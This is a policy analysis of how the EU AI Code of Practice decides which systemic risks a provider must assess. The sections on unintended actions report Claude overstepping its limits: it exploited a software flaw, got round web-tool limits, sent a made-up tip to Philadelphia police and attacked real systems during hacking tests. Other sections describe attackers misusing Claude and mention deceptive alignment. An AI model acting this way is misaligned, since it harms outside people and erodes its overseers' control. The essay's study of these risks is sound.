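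Narayanan and Kapoor also favoured this comparison, and described a framework they had developed with others for applying it to open models, which anyone can download. When applied in 2024, the framework suggested that these models added little risk when used to find software flaws automatically, but substantial risk when used to make intimate images of people without their consent. The comparison therefore left in scope a misuse that no respectable provider intends.

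Estimates of marginal risk depend heavily on what a model is compared with. If each new model raises the risk of some crime by 5% compared with the previous one, and every provider dismisses that increase as negligible, the risk is 63% higher after ten models (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). Comparing each model with a world without any such models would reveal the cumulative increase. With either comparison, the provider has to examine the risk before it can say how much the model adds, so marginal risk works better for assessing risks already on the list than for deciding which risks to include.

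The filters give different results for four possible harms:

| Possible harm | Strict intended-use limit | Marginal risk | Model-level assessment | Observed harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coding assistant puts the same flaw into thousands of products | Included | Depends on how secure programmers' own code is | Included | Included once there are documented cases |
| Users make intimate images of people without their consent | Excluded | Included | Included | Included |
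| A model helps a novice to make a virus | Excluded | Uncertain | Included | Excluded |
| A companion chatbot manipulates many of its users | Included if companionship is an intended use | Depends on the alternative | Excluded, on Microsoft's view | Depends on documented cases |

These arguments support the foreseeability condition in ACT's formula more than the intended-use condition. A provider has limited resources and cannot investigate every danger that somebody can imagine, so it is reasonable to ask for some evidence of how the model's abilities could lead to the harm. A test result or a well-documented crime that the model could make easier would be enough, without a record of past victims.

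The intended-use condition has much weaker support. A provider usually knows more about the uses it planned, and failures in those uses are likely to affect more people. These are reasons to study intended uses in detail, but not to ignore other uses. The argument about context supports a different requirement, that a provider describe a specific situation for each risk. The argument about responsibility supports dividing the work between model-level and system-level assessment.

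ACT also makes a milder request, that the intensity of an assessment should scale with the likely harm. Most of these arguments support that request better than they support ACT's formula, provided that "likely harm" includes severity.

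## What a narrow scope would leave out

ACT's formula is easiest to judge against specific dangers, and the Code names four that every signatory must assess. A provider might advertise a general-purpose model for office work and programming, and forbid its use for weapons, hacking or covert propaganda. Read strictly, "reasonably related" covers only harms that arise during intended use, but a loose reading covers any harm that draws on the same ability as an intended use.

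| Specified risk | Strict reading | Loose reading |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Excluded | Included if an intended use needs the relevant science |
| Cyber offence | Excluded | Included, because programming takes much the same skill |
| Harmful manipulation | Included only if persuasion is an intended use, as in advertising | Included, because fluent writing helps to persuade |
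| Loss of control | Unclear | Unclear, though probably included |

The loose reading does not fully restore weapons to the list. Drafting contracts and writing software require little knowledge of viruses, so this provider could argue that its model's skill in virology serves no intended use. A rival that advertised an identical model to medical researchers could not make that argument.

The strict reading would cover a small part of cyber offence if the provider also sold the model to security firms, which find weaknesses in their clients' networks by attacking them with permission. The provider would then have to consider the risk that a test accidentally affected someone else's server, but it could still ignore a thief who used the model for the same kind of attack without permission.

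Under the strict reading, whether manipulation is in scope depends on who is using the model. An advertising agency and a covert propaganda outfit might request almost the same text. If advertising is an intended use, the scope covers messages that mislead the agency's audience but leaves out the propaganda, even though the provider could learn about both from a single test of the model's persuasiveness.

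Loss of control is hard to fit into a scope based on intended uses because a model could escape human control whatever people are using it for. On the strict reading, whether loss of control is covered depends on whether the model is working for a customer when it happens. The loose reading is a little more helpful, since customers pay for a model's ability to work alone for hours, and a model would need that ability to escape human control. But two equally able models may differ in how often they ignore an instruction to stop, and no intended use requires that tendency.

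### How much of the wider field would go

Researchers have written about many more risks than these four. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) lists 13 categories of systemic risk and 50 sources that contribute to them. The researchers drew these from 86 documents, selected from 1,781 they found in academic databases. They published the paper on 22 November 2024, six days before ACT submitted its survey response.

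A rough sort of the 13 categories under the strict reading gives the following:

- Mostly excluded: security and warfare.
- Partly excluded: democracy, fundamental rights, information, and harms to non-humans.
- Mostly included: discrimination, the economy, the environment, irreversible social change, and the concentration of power.
- No clear answer: control, and failures of governance.

A narrow scope would also exclude about ten of the 50 sources of risk, or leave their inclusion in doubt. Five concern hostile people or governments, such as terrorists who gain access to a model or attackers who feed it deceptive inputs. Another five concern models with harmful aims of their own, including "deceptive alignment", in which a model appears to share its developers' goals during development but behaves differently once released. Several others, such as the ability to persuade, could fall inside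 or outside the scope.

On these counts, ACT could fairly say that a narrow scope would still cover most of the field. But much of what it would cover is difficult for a provider to act on before release. Laboratory tests can't show how many jobs a model will displace, for example. Some of these harms may also fall outside the Act's definition of systemic risk, because they aren't specific to the most advanced models.

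Counting categories is also a poor way to measure danger. Uuk and colleagues put nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological weapons into one category. If they had listed these separately, the share of categories that a narrow scope would mostly exclude would have risen from 2 of 13 (15%) to 5 of 16 (31%), with no change in the risks themselves. They based this first version of their list on a rapid review of papers, many of them not peer-reviewed, and took no position on how plausible any of the risks were.

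In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) gathered 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks and coded 1,480 of them by cause. They classed 35% of these as intentional and 35% as unintentional. For the rest, the frameworks didn't make clear which they were.

The 35% of risks classed as intentional are not the same set as the risks a narrow scope would leave out. In this scheme, a risk is intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and the goal need not be malicious. An employer who replaces half the staff with a model expects them to lose their jobs, but may be using the model as the provider intended. An AI system can also be the one pursuing the goal. Many unintentional harms come from uses the provider never planned, so a narrow scope would leave those out as well.

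The repository's other figures differ from one another. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the project's website, lists seven domains, one of which covers misuse by malicious actors and contains three of the 24 subdomains, or about 13%. A further 13% of the coded risks arise before deployment, when a model has no customers and arguably no intended use. Some of those risks are probably also intentional, so the percentages can't simply be added.

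According to Slattery and colleagues' coding, people who list the risks of AI give deliberate and accidental harm about equal attention, so a provider that ignored deliberate harm would be working from an unusual list. Even the existing lists are incomplete, with the average framework covering only 8 of the 24 subdomains. The coding cannot be used to estimate how much harm would go unexamined, because it does not record how likely or severe each risk is. Slattery and colleagues also had no independent coders check whether the categories give consistent results.

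### Espionage and extortion with Claude

Documented cases better show what the excluded risks look like in practice. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and "distillation" (training another model on Claude's outputs to copy its abilities). At least three of the Code's four specified risks therefore have some counterpart in the misuse one provider found in nine months.

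One group's methods and targets were consistent with Russian state espionage. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies and makers of military drones. It broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and used their networks to send malicious software to guests. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. The group had AI agents test its malicious software against security products and, if it was detected, rewrite it until it was no longer detected.

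Other attackers wanted money. Anthropic suspected they belonged to ShinyHunters, a loose criminal group that steals data and threatens to publish it. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched their code for passwords and access keys developers had left in it. Another broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same operation then collected over 2,100 sets of login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

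These attacks were foreseeable. Anthropic had published reports on misuse in March, August and November 2025, and the November report described a suspected state-sponsored group that used Claude to carry out attacks largely autonomously. A provider that read it could have written a risk scenario covering attacks like those in 2026 without knowing who the victims would be.

On the strict reading, the attacks were unrelated to any intended use, because nobody at Anthropic intended Claude to steal identity records. The loose reading includes them, because Claude helped the attackers write software, manage servers and organise large amounts of data, all of which honest programmers also want it to do.

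Anthropic chose the most notable cases and said they were not typical, so the cases don't show how often people misuse Claude. The company also judged for itself how much difference the model had made. Some of the attackers were skilled and would have stolen a good deal without it. Still, one argument for a narrow scope is that providers should concentrate on harms supported by evidence, and by that standard cyber offence should rank near the top.

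### Emotional and medical conversations

Many harmful conversations involve no crime or hostile purpose. People ask a general chatbot about a frightening symptom, or talk to it at night because nobody else is awake. Researchers have long expected problems from such uses, and the AI Risk Repository has a subdomain for overreliance, which covers emotional dependence and trusting a system in a medical emergency.

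Lawsuits against OpenAI, including one by Adam Raine's family, allege that chatbot conversations about suicidal thoughts have contributed to deaths. Lawsuits can't show how common the harm is, and a risk has to be able to spread at scale to count as systemic. A popular chatbot can meet that condition even with a small failure rate. Suppose 200 million people use one each week and 1 in 1,000 of them, or 200,000 people, mention suicidal thoughts. If the chatbot answers only 1% of them badly, 2,000 people get a bad answer every week.

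The provider could foresee this, but on the strict reading it might still leave such conversations out, depending on whether "intended uses" means permitted uses or advertised ones. The provider may notice that many users bring up the subject, but it won't learn that 1% of the answers are bad until somebody examines them.

### Unintended actions by Claude

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Claude had also used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of these cases to be minimal.

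In July, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 used a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders to say that it might have information about a case. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes the rest of the message: "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area". The model left the name and contact fields blank. Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that a filter treated the message as spam before any detective saw it.

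More serious incidents had come to light over the summer. In July, OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Anthropic responded by reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs and found three in which Claude had reached the open internet, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth and states that Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems in all four. The tests were hacking exercises that Claude's instructions described as simulations with no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

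The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a higher rate of incidents. It asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. By comparison, three incidents in 141,006 runs is about 1 in 47,000. The two figures are not really comparable, because the tasks, the internet access and the threshold for counting an incident all differed, but the gap between them is a reason not to quote either as the general rate at which Claude misbehaves.

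These incidents show models going beyond what people had authorised, which is one way a loss of control in the Code's full sense might begin. They did not amount to such a loss, since people could still stop and change the models. The general danger was foreseeable. The Act's preamble, quoted by Uuk and colleagues, mentioned "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" in 2024. Even without predicting the police form, people could have expected that a model with a web browser might submit something it shouldn't.

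ACT would have a reasonable argument about intended use. Anthropic believes the behaviour in its four hacking incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. It also noted that Claude kept to the exercises, sometimes tried to stop, and never hid what it had done. But when researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Mythos 5 still attacked, while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm.

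The October cases are closer to ordinary work. Some came from the company's internal use of Claude, and customers also want an assistant that can fill in forms and fetch data. The strict reading would probably cover a false form that Claude submitted while doing a job for an employee, but probably not the same form submitted in an evaluation, even though the police would receive the same message.

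### A description the provider writes

Under ACT's formula, the provider would have some control over how much it has to examine, because it decides what the model is for. Suppose two companies sell identical models. The first forbids using its model for malware and weapons. The second also forbids medical advice, companionship and election campaigning, but does little to enforce this, so its customers use the model in much the same ways as the first company's. If intended uses are the permitted ones, the second company has three fewer subjects to examine on the strict reading. Adding three lines to a policy takes almost no effort, while testing a model's medical advice properly might take months.

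A provider whose acceptable use policy forbids help with nerve agents has already thought of that misuse, so the risk is foreseeable and meets the first of ACT's two conditions. But the ban also shows that the use is not intended, so on the strict reading the risk fails the second. Because providers tend to forbid the uses that worry them most, the formula would exclude many of the dangers they had recognised and taken seriously, while retaining those from uses they saw no need to forbid.

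A ban is also of little use without testing. A company that forbids help with nerve agents has to examine that forbidden use to learn whether its model refuses such requests, whether a patient user can get around the refusal, and how useful the resulting answers would be.

Some checks discourage a provider from describing its model too narrowly. In the part of its response about transparency, The App Association wanted firms that build on a model to receive documentation of its intended use cases, populations and applications, with enough detail to judge when a tool is suitable. A provider that left out medical uses to avoid work might lose hospitals as customers. Officials could also compare the description with the provider's advertisements. But these checks work only for uses that earn money, and a provider can declare that its model is not for making nerve agents without losing any customers.

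The incentive argument is a prediction about how companies would behave, and it has little direct evidence because the Code has never had such a limit. Some companies would keep examining misuse to protect their reputations or because they care about the problem. Anthropic published its misuse report partly because it considered disclosure a responsibility. The limit would affect a competitor that preferred to save money more.

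Adding reasonably foreseeable misuse to the formula, as product-safety engineers do, would remove the oddity, provided that "misuse" included deliberate crime.

### Replies in defence of a narrow scope

Defenders of the narrow scope can answer that others still deal with the dangers a provider leaves off its list. Criminal law punishes theft and blackmail, and firms that turn a model into a product have their own duties. This argument is strongest where such a firm exists. A company that builds a therapy app, for example, knows that its users may be in distress and can test the finished app more realistically than the model's provider can.

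The espionage case had no such firm, because the attackers built their own tools around Claude. A group working for a foreign state also has little to fear from the police in the countries it attacks. In the extortion cases, criminals stole AI access keys from their victims and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so the customer responsible for that key was itself a victim. Criminal law is even less useful in the Philadelphia case, because no person had decided to send the police a false tip.

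The second reply, that monitoring after release can catch what the first assessment missed, is only partly right, because attackers can do serious damage before anyone intervenes. Anthropic disrupted every operation in its misuse report and used what it learned to improve its safeguards. But one attacker went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours, and another breach took only hours from first access to bulk theft of data. Criminals had taken more than a terabyte from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, by the time anyone intervened.

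Monitoring took even longer to catch the unintended actions. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts, so an incident from January 2026 came to light only in August, while staff were gathering material for an outside evaluator. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. It found nothing else as serious, but a provider that had left such behaviour off its list of risks would have had little reason to search. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026), Anthropic told the police about the Philadelphia case on 7 October, more than two months after the event.

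Better monitoring can prevent harm as well as record it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that monitors for a model trying to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports a simpler precaution, cutting off live web access for internal evaluations. Both are sensible, but they depended on someone having identified the danger, which in this case took a series of incidents on real systems.

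Preparing for misuse in advance may have worked better. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, which have safeguards that greatly reduce their ability to do harmful cyber work. The safeguards may not fully explain this finding, since attackers may have gone undetected or preferred models they already knew. But a company is unlikely to build such safeguards unless it has already considered what criminals might do with a stronger model.

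A final reply is that ACT may have meant the loose reading, which keeps the serious dual-use risks in scope. That reading does cover the espionage and extortion cases, and most harm in emotional conversations, because each involves an ability that ordinary customers want. A provider that applied it broadly would miss few of the documented cases but would also save little work.

The loose reading works less well for the false tip to the police. It connects the incident to an intended use because filling in web forms is a useful ability. A provider that thought only about abilities might test whether Claude can fill in a form correctly, and Claude would pass. To find the problem, the provider would have to test whether Claude invents a witness statement and sends it to a real police force without being asked.

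## How the EU's Code of Practice set the scope

The AI Act limits which risks a provider must identify, based on what a model's advanced capabilities could cause and how far the harm could spread. The Code of Practice had to turn this limit into a procedure. Over three drafts and a final text, it shortened the list of compulsory risks and moved the word "foreseeable" from one measure to another, but it never adopted ACT's condition that a risk must relate to a model's intended uses.

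### The definition in Article 3(65)

Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and able to spread at scale across the value chain, meaning the firms that build on a model and the people who use their products. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable" negative effects on people's health or safety, public security, fundamental rights or society in general.

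The word "foreseeable" describes effects, not uses. A provider that can foresee its model might help someone start an epidemic can foresee a negative effect on public health, even if it never intended that use and its terms forbid it.

Actual effects count whether or not anyone foresaw them. Suppose a popular chatbot turns out to discourage many patients from taking their medicine, for a reason no expert had predicted. Once the provider learns of this, it cannot leave the risk off its list as unforeseeable.

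Read literally, the definition lets a risk qualify because of the models' reach, meaning the very large number of people who use them, even if its effects are not foreseeable. This matters less in practice than on paper, because a provider cannot list a harm that nobody has thought of. It could matter in a dispute about a known but minor fault that does little harm to each user but is significant because there are, say, 200 million users.

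Recital 110 of the Act describes systemic risks as influenced by "conditions of misuse", among other factors, and notes that international approaches have drawn attention to intentional misuse and to unintended problems of control. A reading of "systemic risk" that excluded intentional misuse would be hard to reconcile with this recital.

ACT's foreseeability condition has a basis in the Act's definition of systemic risk, but a risk can also qualify through its actual effects or the model's reach. The intended-use condition has no basis in the definition and conflicts with the recital.

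The Act itself requires that a systemic risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. A model that finds unknown flaws in a hospital's network and exploits them without human help probably poses such a risk, but one that writes insulting emails probably doesn't, because weak models have been able to do that for years. This requirement can exclude harms from intended use as easily as harms from misuse, and the Code's drafters came to rely on it heavily.

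### From six compulsory risks to four

The AI Office published the first draft on 14 November 2024, according to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* by CSIS, an American policy research centre. The independent experts who wrote the draft for the European Commission listed six risks that every signatory would treat as systemic: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; the automated use of models for AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. Signatories could choose to add others.

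The first draft also came closest to limiting risk identification to the provider's plans. Signatories were to determine which systemic risks were "particularly relevant" to the proposed development, placing on the market or use of the model, so a provider might have argued that only its own proposed uses mattered. But the same draft classed risks by whether they were intentional and by who drives them, from states and individuals to autonomous AI agents, and those categories make little sense if deliberate misuse is out of scope.

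According to the European Commission, the second draft followed on 19 December. It moved automated AI research into a category called "loss of human oversight", leaving five compulsory risks. A note excluded the intentional misuse of models from the discrimination category. The drafters attached no such note to weapons or cyber offence, which suggests that they expected those categories to cover misuse.

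The second draft also explained how the drafters had chosen the five risks. Besides the criteria in the Act, they had considered whether major international frameworks recognised a risk, whether anyone had shown that it could be assessed, and whether a provider could assess it meaningfully. The last of these is close to Microsoft's request in April 2025 to confine the list to risks that a provider can assess at the model level. By then the drafters had removed these practical considerations because they might change and could depend on each signatory's circumstances.

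In March 2025, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* cut the compulsory list to four by dropping discrimination. It also required signatories to add other systemic risks if it could "be reasonably foreseen" that the model would pose them and they were specific to its high-impact capabilities.

The third draft was also the most explicit about misuse. It required signatories to write at least one scenario for each selected risk, taking into account reasonably foreseeable uses and misuses, "whether negligent, reckless, or wilful". Product safety similarly pairs intended use with foreseeable misuse, but safety engineers leave partly open whether that misuse includes crime. The draft plainly includes crime because it covers wilful misuse.

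The final July 2025 chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, kept the four compulsory risks and removed both of these references to foreseeability.

| Version | Compulsory risks | Other risks | Where foreseeability matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Six | Signatories may add them | The systems that testers imitate |
| December 2024 | Five | Signatories consider a list of further risks | The criteria for selecting risks, taken from the Act |
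| March 2025 | Four | Signatories add those they can reasonably foresee | Selecting further risks, writing scenarios, imitating systems |
| July 2025 | Four | Signatories compile risks that "could stem from the model" | Imitating systems, comparing models, anticipating future risk |

Changing the wording from risks that a model foreseeably "will pose" to risks that "could stem" from it widens the search. A provider might think its model is unlikely ever to disrupt financial markets and still accept that it could. Foreseeability still matters at this step, because a risk must meet the Act's definition to stay on the list. But the provider now considers that definition after compiling candidate risks, so it has at least written down the doubtful ones.

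There isn't enough evidence to credit or blame ACT for any of this. In the third draft's opening statement, Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2025) counted 354 submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second. The notes to that draft attribute several changes to feedback but don't identify whose, and the final chapter has no such notes. For a few months the drafters used a foreseeability condition for the optional risks, which was part of what ACT wanted, but the texts don't show where the idea came from.

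### How a signatory compiles its list

Under Measure 2.1 of the final Code, signatories start from the five types of risk in the Act's definition: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They also draw on a list of examples that includes major accidents, public mental health, discrimination, privacy, democratic processes, concentration of power, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. In the third draft, the heading of the corresponding list described it as being for "potential consideration". Under the final Code, signatories "will draw upon" the list, although they need not conclude that any example is a systemic risk of their model.

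Public mental health is a good test of the procedure because it was not among the third draft's examples and it covers the emotional conversations that a narrow scope might exclude. The provider of a popular chatbot would take the example from the list, then look at incident reports and at what it knows of similar models. This step would bring up the lawsuits over chatbots and suicide. The provider would then ask whether the risk has the three characteristics that Samwald and colleagues call essential, all taken from Article 3(65). The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale.

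A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could easily meet the last two, but the first is harder to meet. The provider could say that emotional dependence is nothing new, since people confided in a simple chatbot called ELIZA in the 1960s. A critic could reply that a model which remembers months of conversation and adapts to each user's mood poses a different risk. If the provider's argument prevailed, the risk would be removed from the list at this step. The provider would still have to describe its identification process in the Model Report, so the AI Office could question the decision.

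The signatory also examines the possible sources of each risk. The Code lists 14 capabilities, 10 propensities (tendencies in how a model behaves) and 13 other factors, and the list is open-ended. None of the 37 is an intended use. One of the other factors is the balance between attack and defence, including the "number, capacity, and motivation of malicious actors to misuse the model". Another is "inappropriate use of the model", such as using it for work that doesn't match its capabilities. A clinic could do this without malice by relying on a model that is bad at diagnosis to diagnose patients.

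The Code's list of propensities helps explain cases that neither intended use nor capability accounts for. Claude needed only the ability to fill in a web form to send its false tip to the Philadelphia police. The failure was closer to the propensity that the Code calls "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard to legal duties or to other people's protected interests. One false tip falls well short of a systemic risk, but a provider working through the list would have a reason to test for the tendency behind it.

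The glossary closes another possible loophole by defining the use of a model as use "by the Signatory or other actors". The term "other actors" isn't limited to customers or people who follow the rules, so the definition covers a thief using a stolen access key. It also covers a company's own research team using the model before release.

Measure 2.2, on scenarios, is weaker than its predecessor. Signatories must develop "appropriate" scenarios for each identified risk, in appropriate number and detail, but the measure no longer refers to negligent, reckless or wilful misuse. The omission makes little difference for weapons and cyber offence, because the Code defines both risks partly by how far a model lowers the barriers for malicious actors. It might matter for a risk that the signatory has added itself. A provider that listed privacy could write a scenario in which its chatbot accidentally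 reveals personal data, but none in which a stalker uses it to find a victim's address. An official could object that this was not appropriate, but could no longer cite an express rule.

The Code treats a provider's intentions as information for the AI Office. The Model Report must describe how people have used the model and how the provider expects them to use it, and list the topics on which the provider intends the model to refuse instructions. On a strict reading of ACT's formula, forbidding a use would help to take it off the list of risks. In a Model Report, the same ban can help an official find gaps in the provider's risk identification or testing. For example, if a provider trains its model to refuse questions about nerve agents, the official can look for the matching risk and ask about the tests.

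### Testing for attackers as well as customers

The drafters kept open-ended testing but changed its place in the procedure. In the first draft it was a separate exercise, meant partly to find risks that the signatory had not yet identified. The second draft added a target for larger companies to spend 10% of research hours on exploratory safety work, but the drafters withdrew it in the third draft because companies could game it. In the final Code, Measure 3.2 makes open-ended testing part of evaluating each identified risk, to reveal unexpected behaviour, the limits of the model's capabilities, or "emergent properties".

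ACT had wanted the drafters to delete open-ended red teaming by outsiders. The final measure no longer requires civil society representatives to take part in it, although a recital encourages signatories to involve them. Independent evaluators must still test the model for each identified risk, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or the signatory has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. After release, a signatory must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. The drafters kept much of the outside scrutiny but tied it more closely to the existing list.

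Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires testers to bring out the full range of what a model can do, using at least state-of-the-art methods. They must at a minimum match two groups of people.

The first group is "misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario". If a scenario involves a criminal group that writes its own attack software, testers need comparable tools and enough computing power, and may have to retrain the model to remove its refusals. Harmless answers to questions typed into a chat window aren't sufficient evidence. Better tools can make a very large difference, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores showed.

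The second group is ordinary users. Testers must reproduce the context in which the provider expects people to use the model, including its tools. This covers products that the provider is planning or considering, as well as products that others have built on similar models, if the provider knows of them and cannot rule out a similar use of its own model. A company that plans to sell only a writing assistant would have to consider web-browsing agents if its rivals' customers were already building them.

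Here a provider's plans are useful because they help testers build a realistic set-up. For example, testers checking whether a model leaks confidential messages benefit from knowing that it will have access to a company's email. But the test conditions also include the skills of people the provider would never accept as customers.

The phrase "relevant to the systemic risk scenario" is the weak point, since the signatory writes the scenarios. If every cyber scenario involves an amateur, testers need only match an amateur's skill. Samwald and colleagues were much more precise about outsiders who try to steal a model. They describe a group roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals, working for several months with up to €1 million and existing attack infrastructure. They give no such profile for people who misuse a model after release. Adding one would make it harder for signatories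 to write scenarios around conveniently weak attackers.

### Where foreseeability still limits the work

The final Code uses foreseeability in several places, and it does not always reduce what a provider must do.

Under the Code, a signatory should take into account the software into which others may integrate its model, and the computing power available when people run it, "as reasonably foreseeable". This is a fair answer to the complaint that nobody can assess every future product. The provider has to think about the likely kinds of product, such as coding assistants and agents that control a browser, but not about each individual product.

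Foreseeability also helps determine whether a provider can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one for a particular risk. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and minor increases that add no material risk. The provider must not reasonably foresee any materially different risk scenario, and must know of no difference between the models that could foreseeably increase the risk significantly. If the model meets these conditions, the provider can skip the independent evaluation for that risk.

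Suppose a provider releases a smaller version of its model with the same scores at a tenth of the price. A fraudster with €1,000 who could previously pay for 10,000 conversations with potential victims can now pay for 100,000. A provider that considers criminals would foresee this and hesitate to call the models similar, while one that thinks only about customers would just see a cheaper product. The Code lists scalability as a source of risk, which pushes providers to consider criminals too, but the exemption still depends on how widely the provider has looked for risks.

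A model that was on the market before the Code's publication can serve as the safe point of comparison without having gone through the Code's assessment, if the signatory knows it well and has no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. This saves repeated work on familiar models, but a risk missed in the older model can be missed again in the new one, at least until somebody finds a reason for doubt. If the older model loses its status as a safe comparison, the signatory has six months to find another or complete the work it had skipped.

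Elsewhere, the Code uses foreseeability to extend a provider's duties to future models and risks. A signatory must estimate when it reasonably foresees having a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached. In its Model Report, it must describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its case for release would no longer hold. If it can reasonably foresee that a currently acceptable risk will soon become unacceptable, it must act before proceeding.

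Recital (g) adds the precautionary principle, which in EU law allows protective action before the scientific evidence is complete. Signatories recognise its importance for systemic risks where missing or poor data prevent a full assessment. They also accept that they should extrapolate current trends in adoption and research when identifying risks. The draft had included similar wording since December 2024.

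Extrapolation can reveal a risk that a provider looking only at current figures might dismiss as too small to be systemic. Suppose 5 million people use a model and about 1 in 100,000 of them suffers serious harm each year, which is about 50 people. If the number of users triples every year, there will be 45 million after two years, and at the same rate about 450 people a year will be harmed.

This is hard to reconcile with ACT's wish to leave out "hypothetical" cases, since a trend that has not yet continued is hypothetical. But the recital does not oblige providers to study every imaginable disaster. Extrapolation must start from an existing trend, and another recital requires the depth of an assessment to be proportionate to the risk. The two recitals are consistent if providers apply precaution when deciding which risks to list and proportionality when deciding how much work to do on each.

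### The complaint that the list was too short

ACT thought the drafts covered too much, while others thought they covered too little. Both were partly reacting to the question of which risks a provider should have to examine regardless of its own view of them.

CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objected that the third draft's selected risks included none of the fundamental-rights risks named in recital 110, such as harmful bias, discrimination and damage to privacy. In a letter the same month, seven members of the European Parliament complained to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, that assessments of such risks had become "suddenly entirely voluntary".

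"Entirely" was a slight exaggeration, because the third draft required signatories to select any further systemic risk they could reasonably foresee, if it was specific to high-impact capabilities. But the drafters' note described the additional risks as ones that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future", so the politicians had good reason to read the text as they did.

The drafters said they had narrowed the list to risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They considered some of the risks they removed serious but better covered elsewhere, such as in the Act's rules on AI systems, data-protection law or the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. This reasoning is partly convincing for discrimination. A much weaker model can also rank job applicants unfairly, and the firm that builds the recruitment software has its own duties as the provider of a high-risk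 system. But if thousands of firms build on one model, they may all inherit the same bias, and the model's provider is in the best position to notice it.

Critics who wanted a better list of systemic risks disagreed about what was wrong with this one. Hugging Face welcomed much of the work on evidence and on making release decisions more transparent, but objected that the third draft enshrined two of the most problematic categories of systemic risk.

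The final Code partly addressed the concerns of the fundamental-rights critics. Signatories must now draw upon discrimination, privacy and democratic processes as examples when identifying risks. The Code's description of manipulation, one of the four compulsory risks, also includes harm to democratic processes and fundamental rights. But a signatory can still decide that discrimination is not specific to high-impact capabilities and leave it out of its list of risks. If it does list discrimination, it has more freedom in judging it than it has with the compulsory risks, for which it must define measurable risk tiers. For discrimination, it may use other criteria where such tiers are unsuitable.

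The Code's scope is almost the reverse of what a strict reading of ACT's formula would have produced. The Code requires providers to assess risks from weapons and cyber offence, which the formula would have excluded because they usually involve uses that a provider forbids. Assessing discrimination is optional under the Code, but the formula would mostly have kept it, since discrimination usually arises when people use a model as intended.

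### Signature and enforcement

About two dozen companies had signed the Code by the start of August 2025. A company reluctant to sign might object that the Code goes beyond the AI Act. The European Commission maintains that the Code creates no new obligations and only helps providers meet existing ones.

The Commission has the stronger case on including misuse, because recital 110 already mentions it. The objection is stronger against the detailed procedures. For example, the Act does not require a provider to give outside evaluators free access to a version of its model with few safeguards, and a provider might reasonably believe it can assess its risks well without doing so.

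Article 55 also applies to companies that refuse to sign the Code, so refusing does not give them a narrower definition of systemic risk. The AI Office noted during the drafting that "systemic risk" has to mean the same thing for all providers, and that parts of the list might therefore belong in its own guidelines. A non-signatory could still propose to examine only intended uses, but would have to justify that under the text of the Act.

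For the first year, until August 2026, the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith and did not accuse them of breaking the Act. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to request information, obtain access to models and order recalls, powers set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also impose fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million, far more than most of the tests it might skip would cost.

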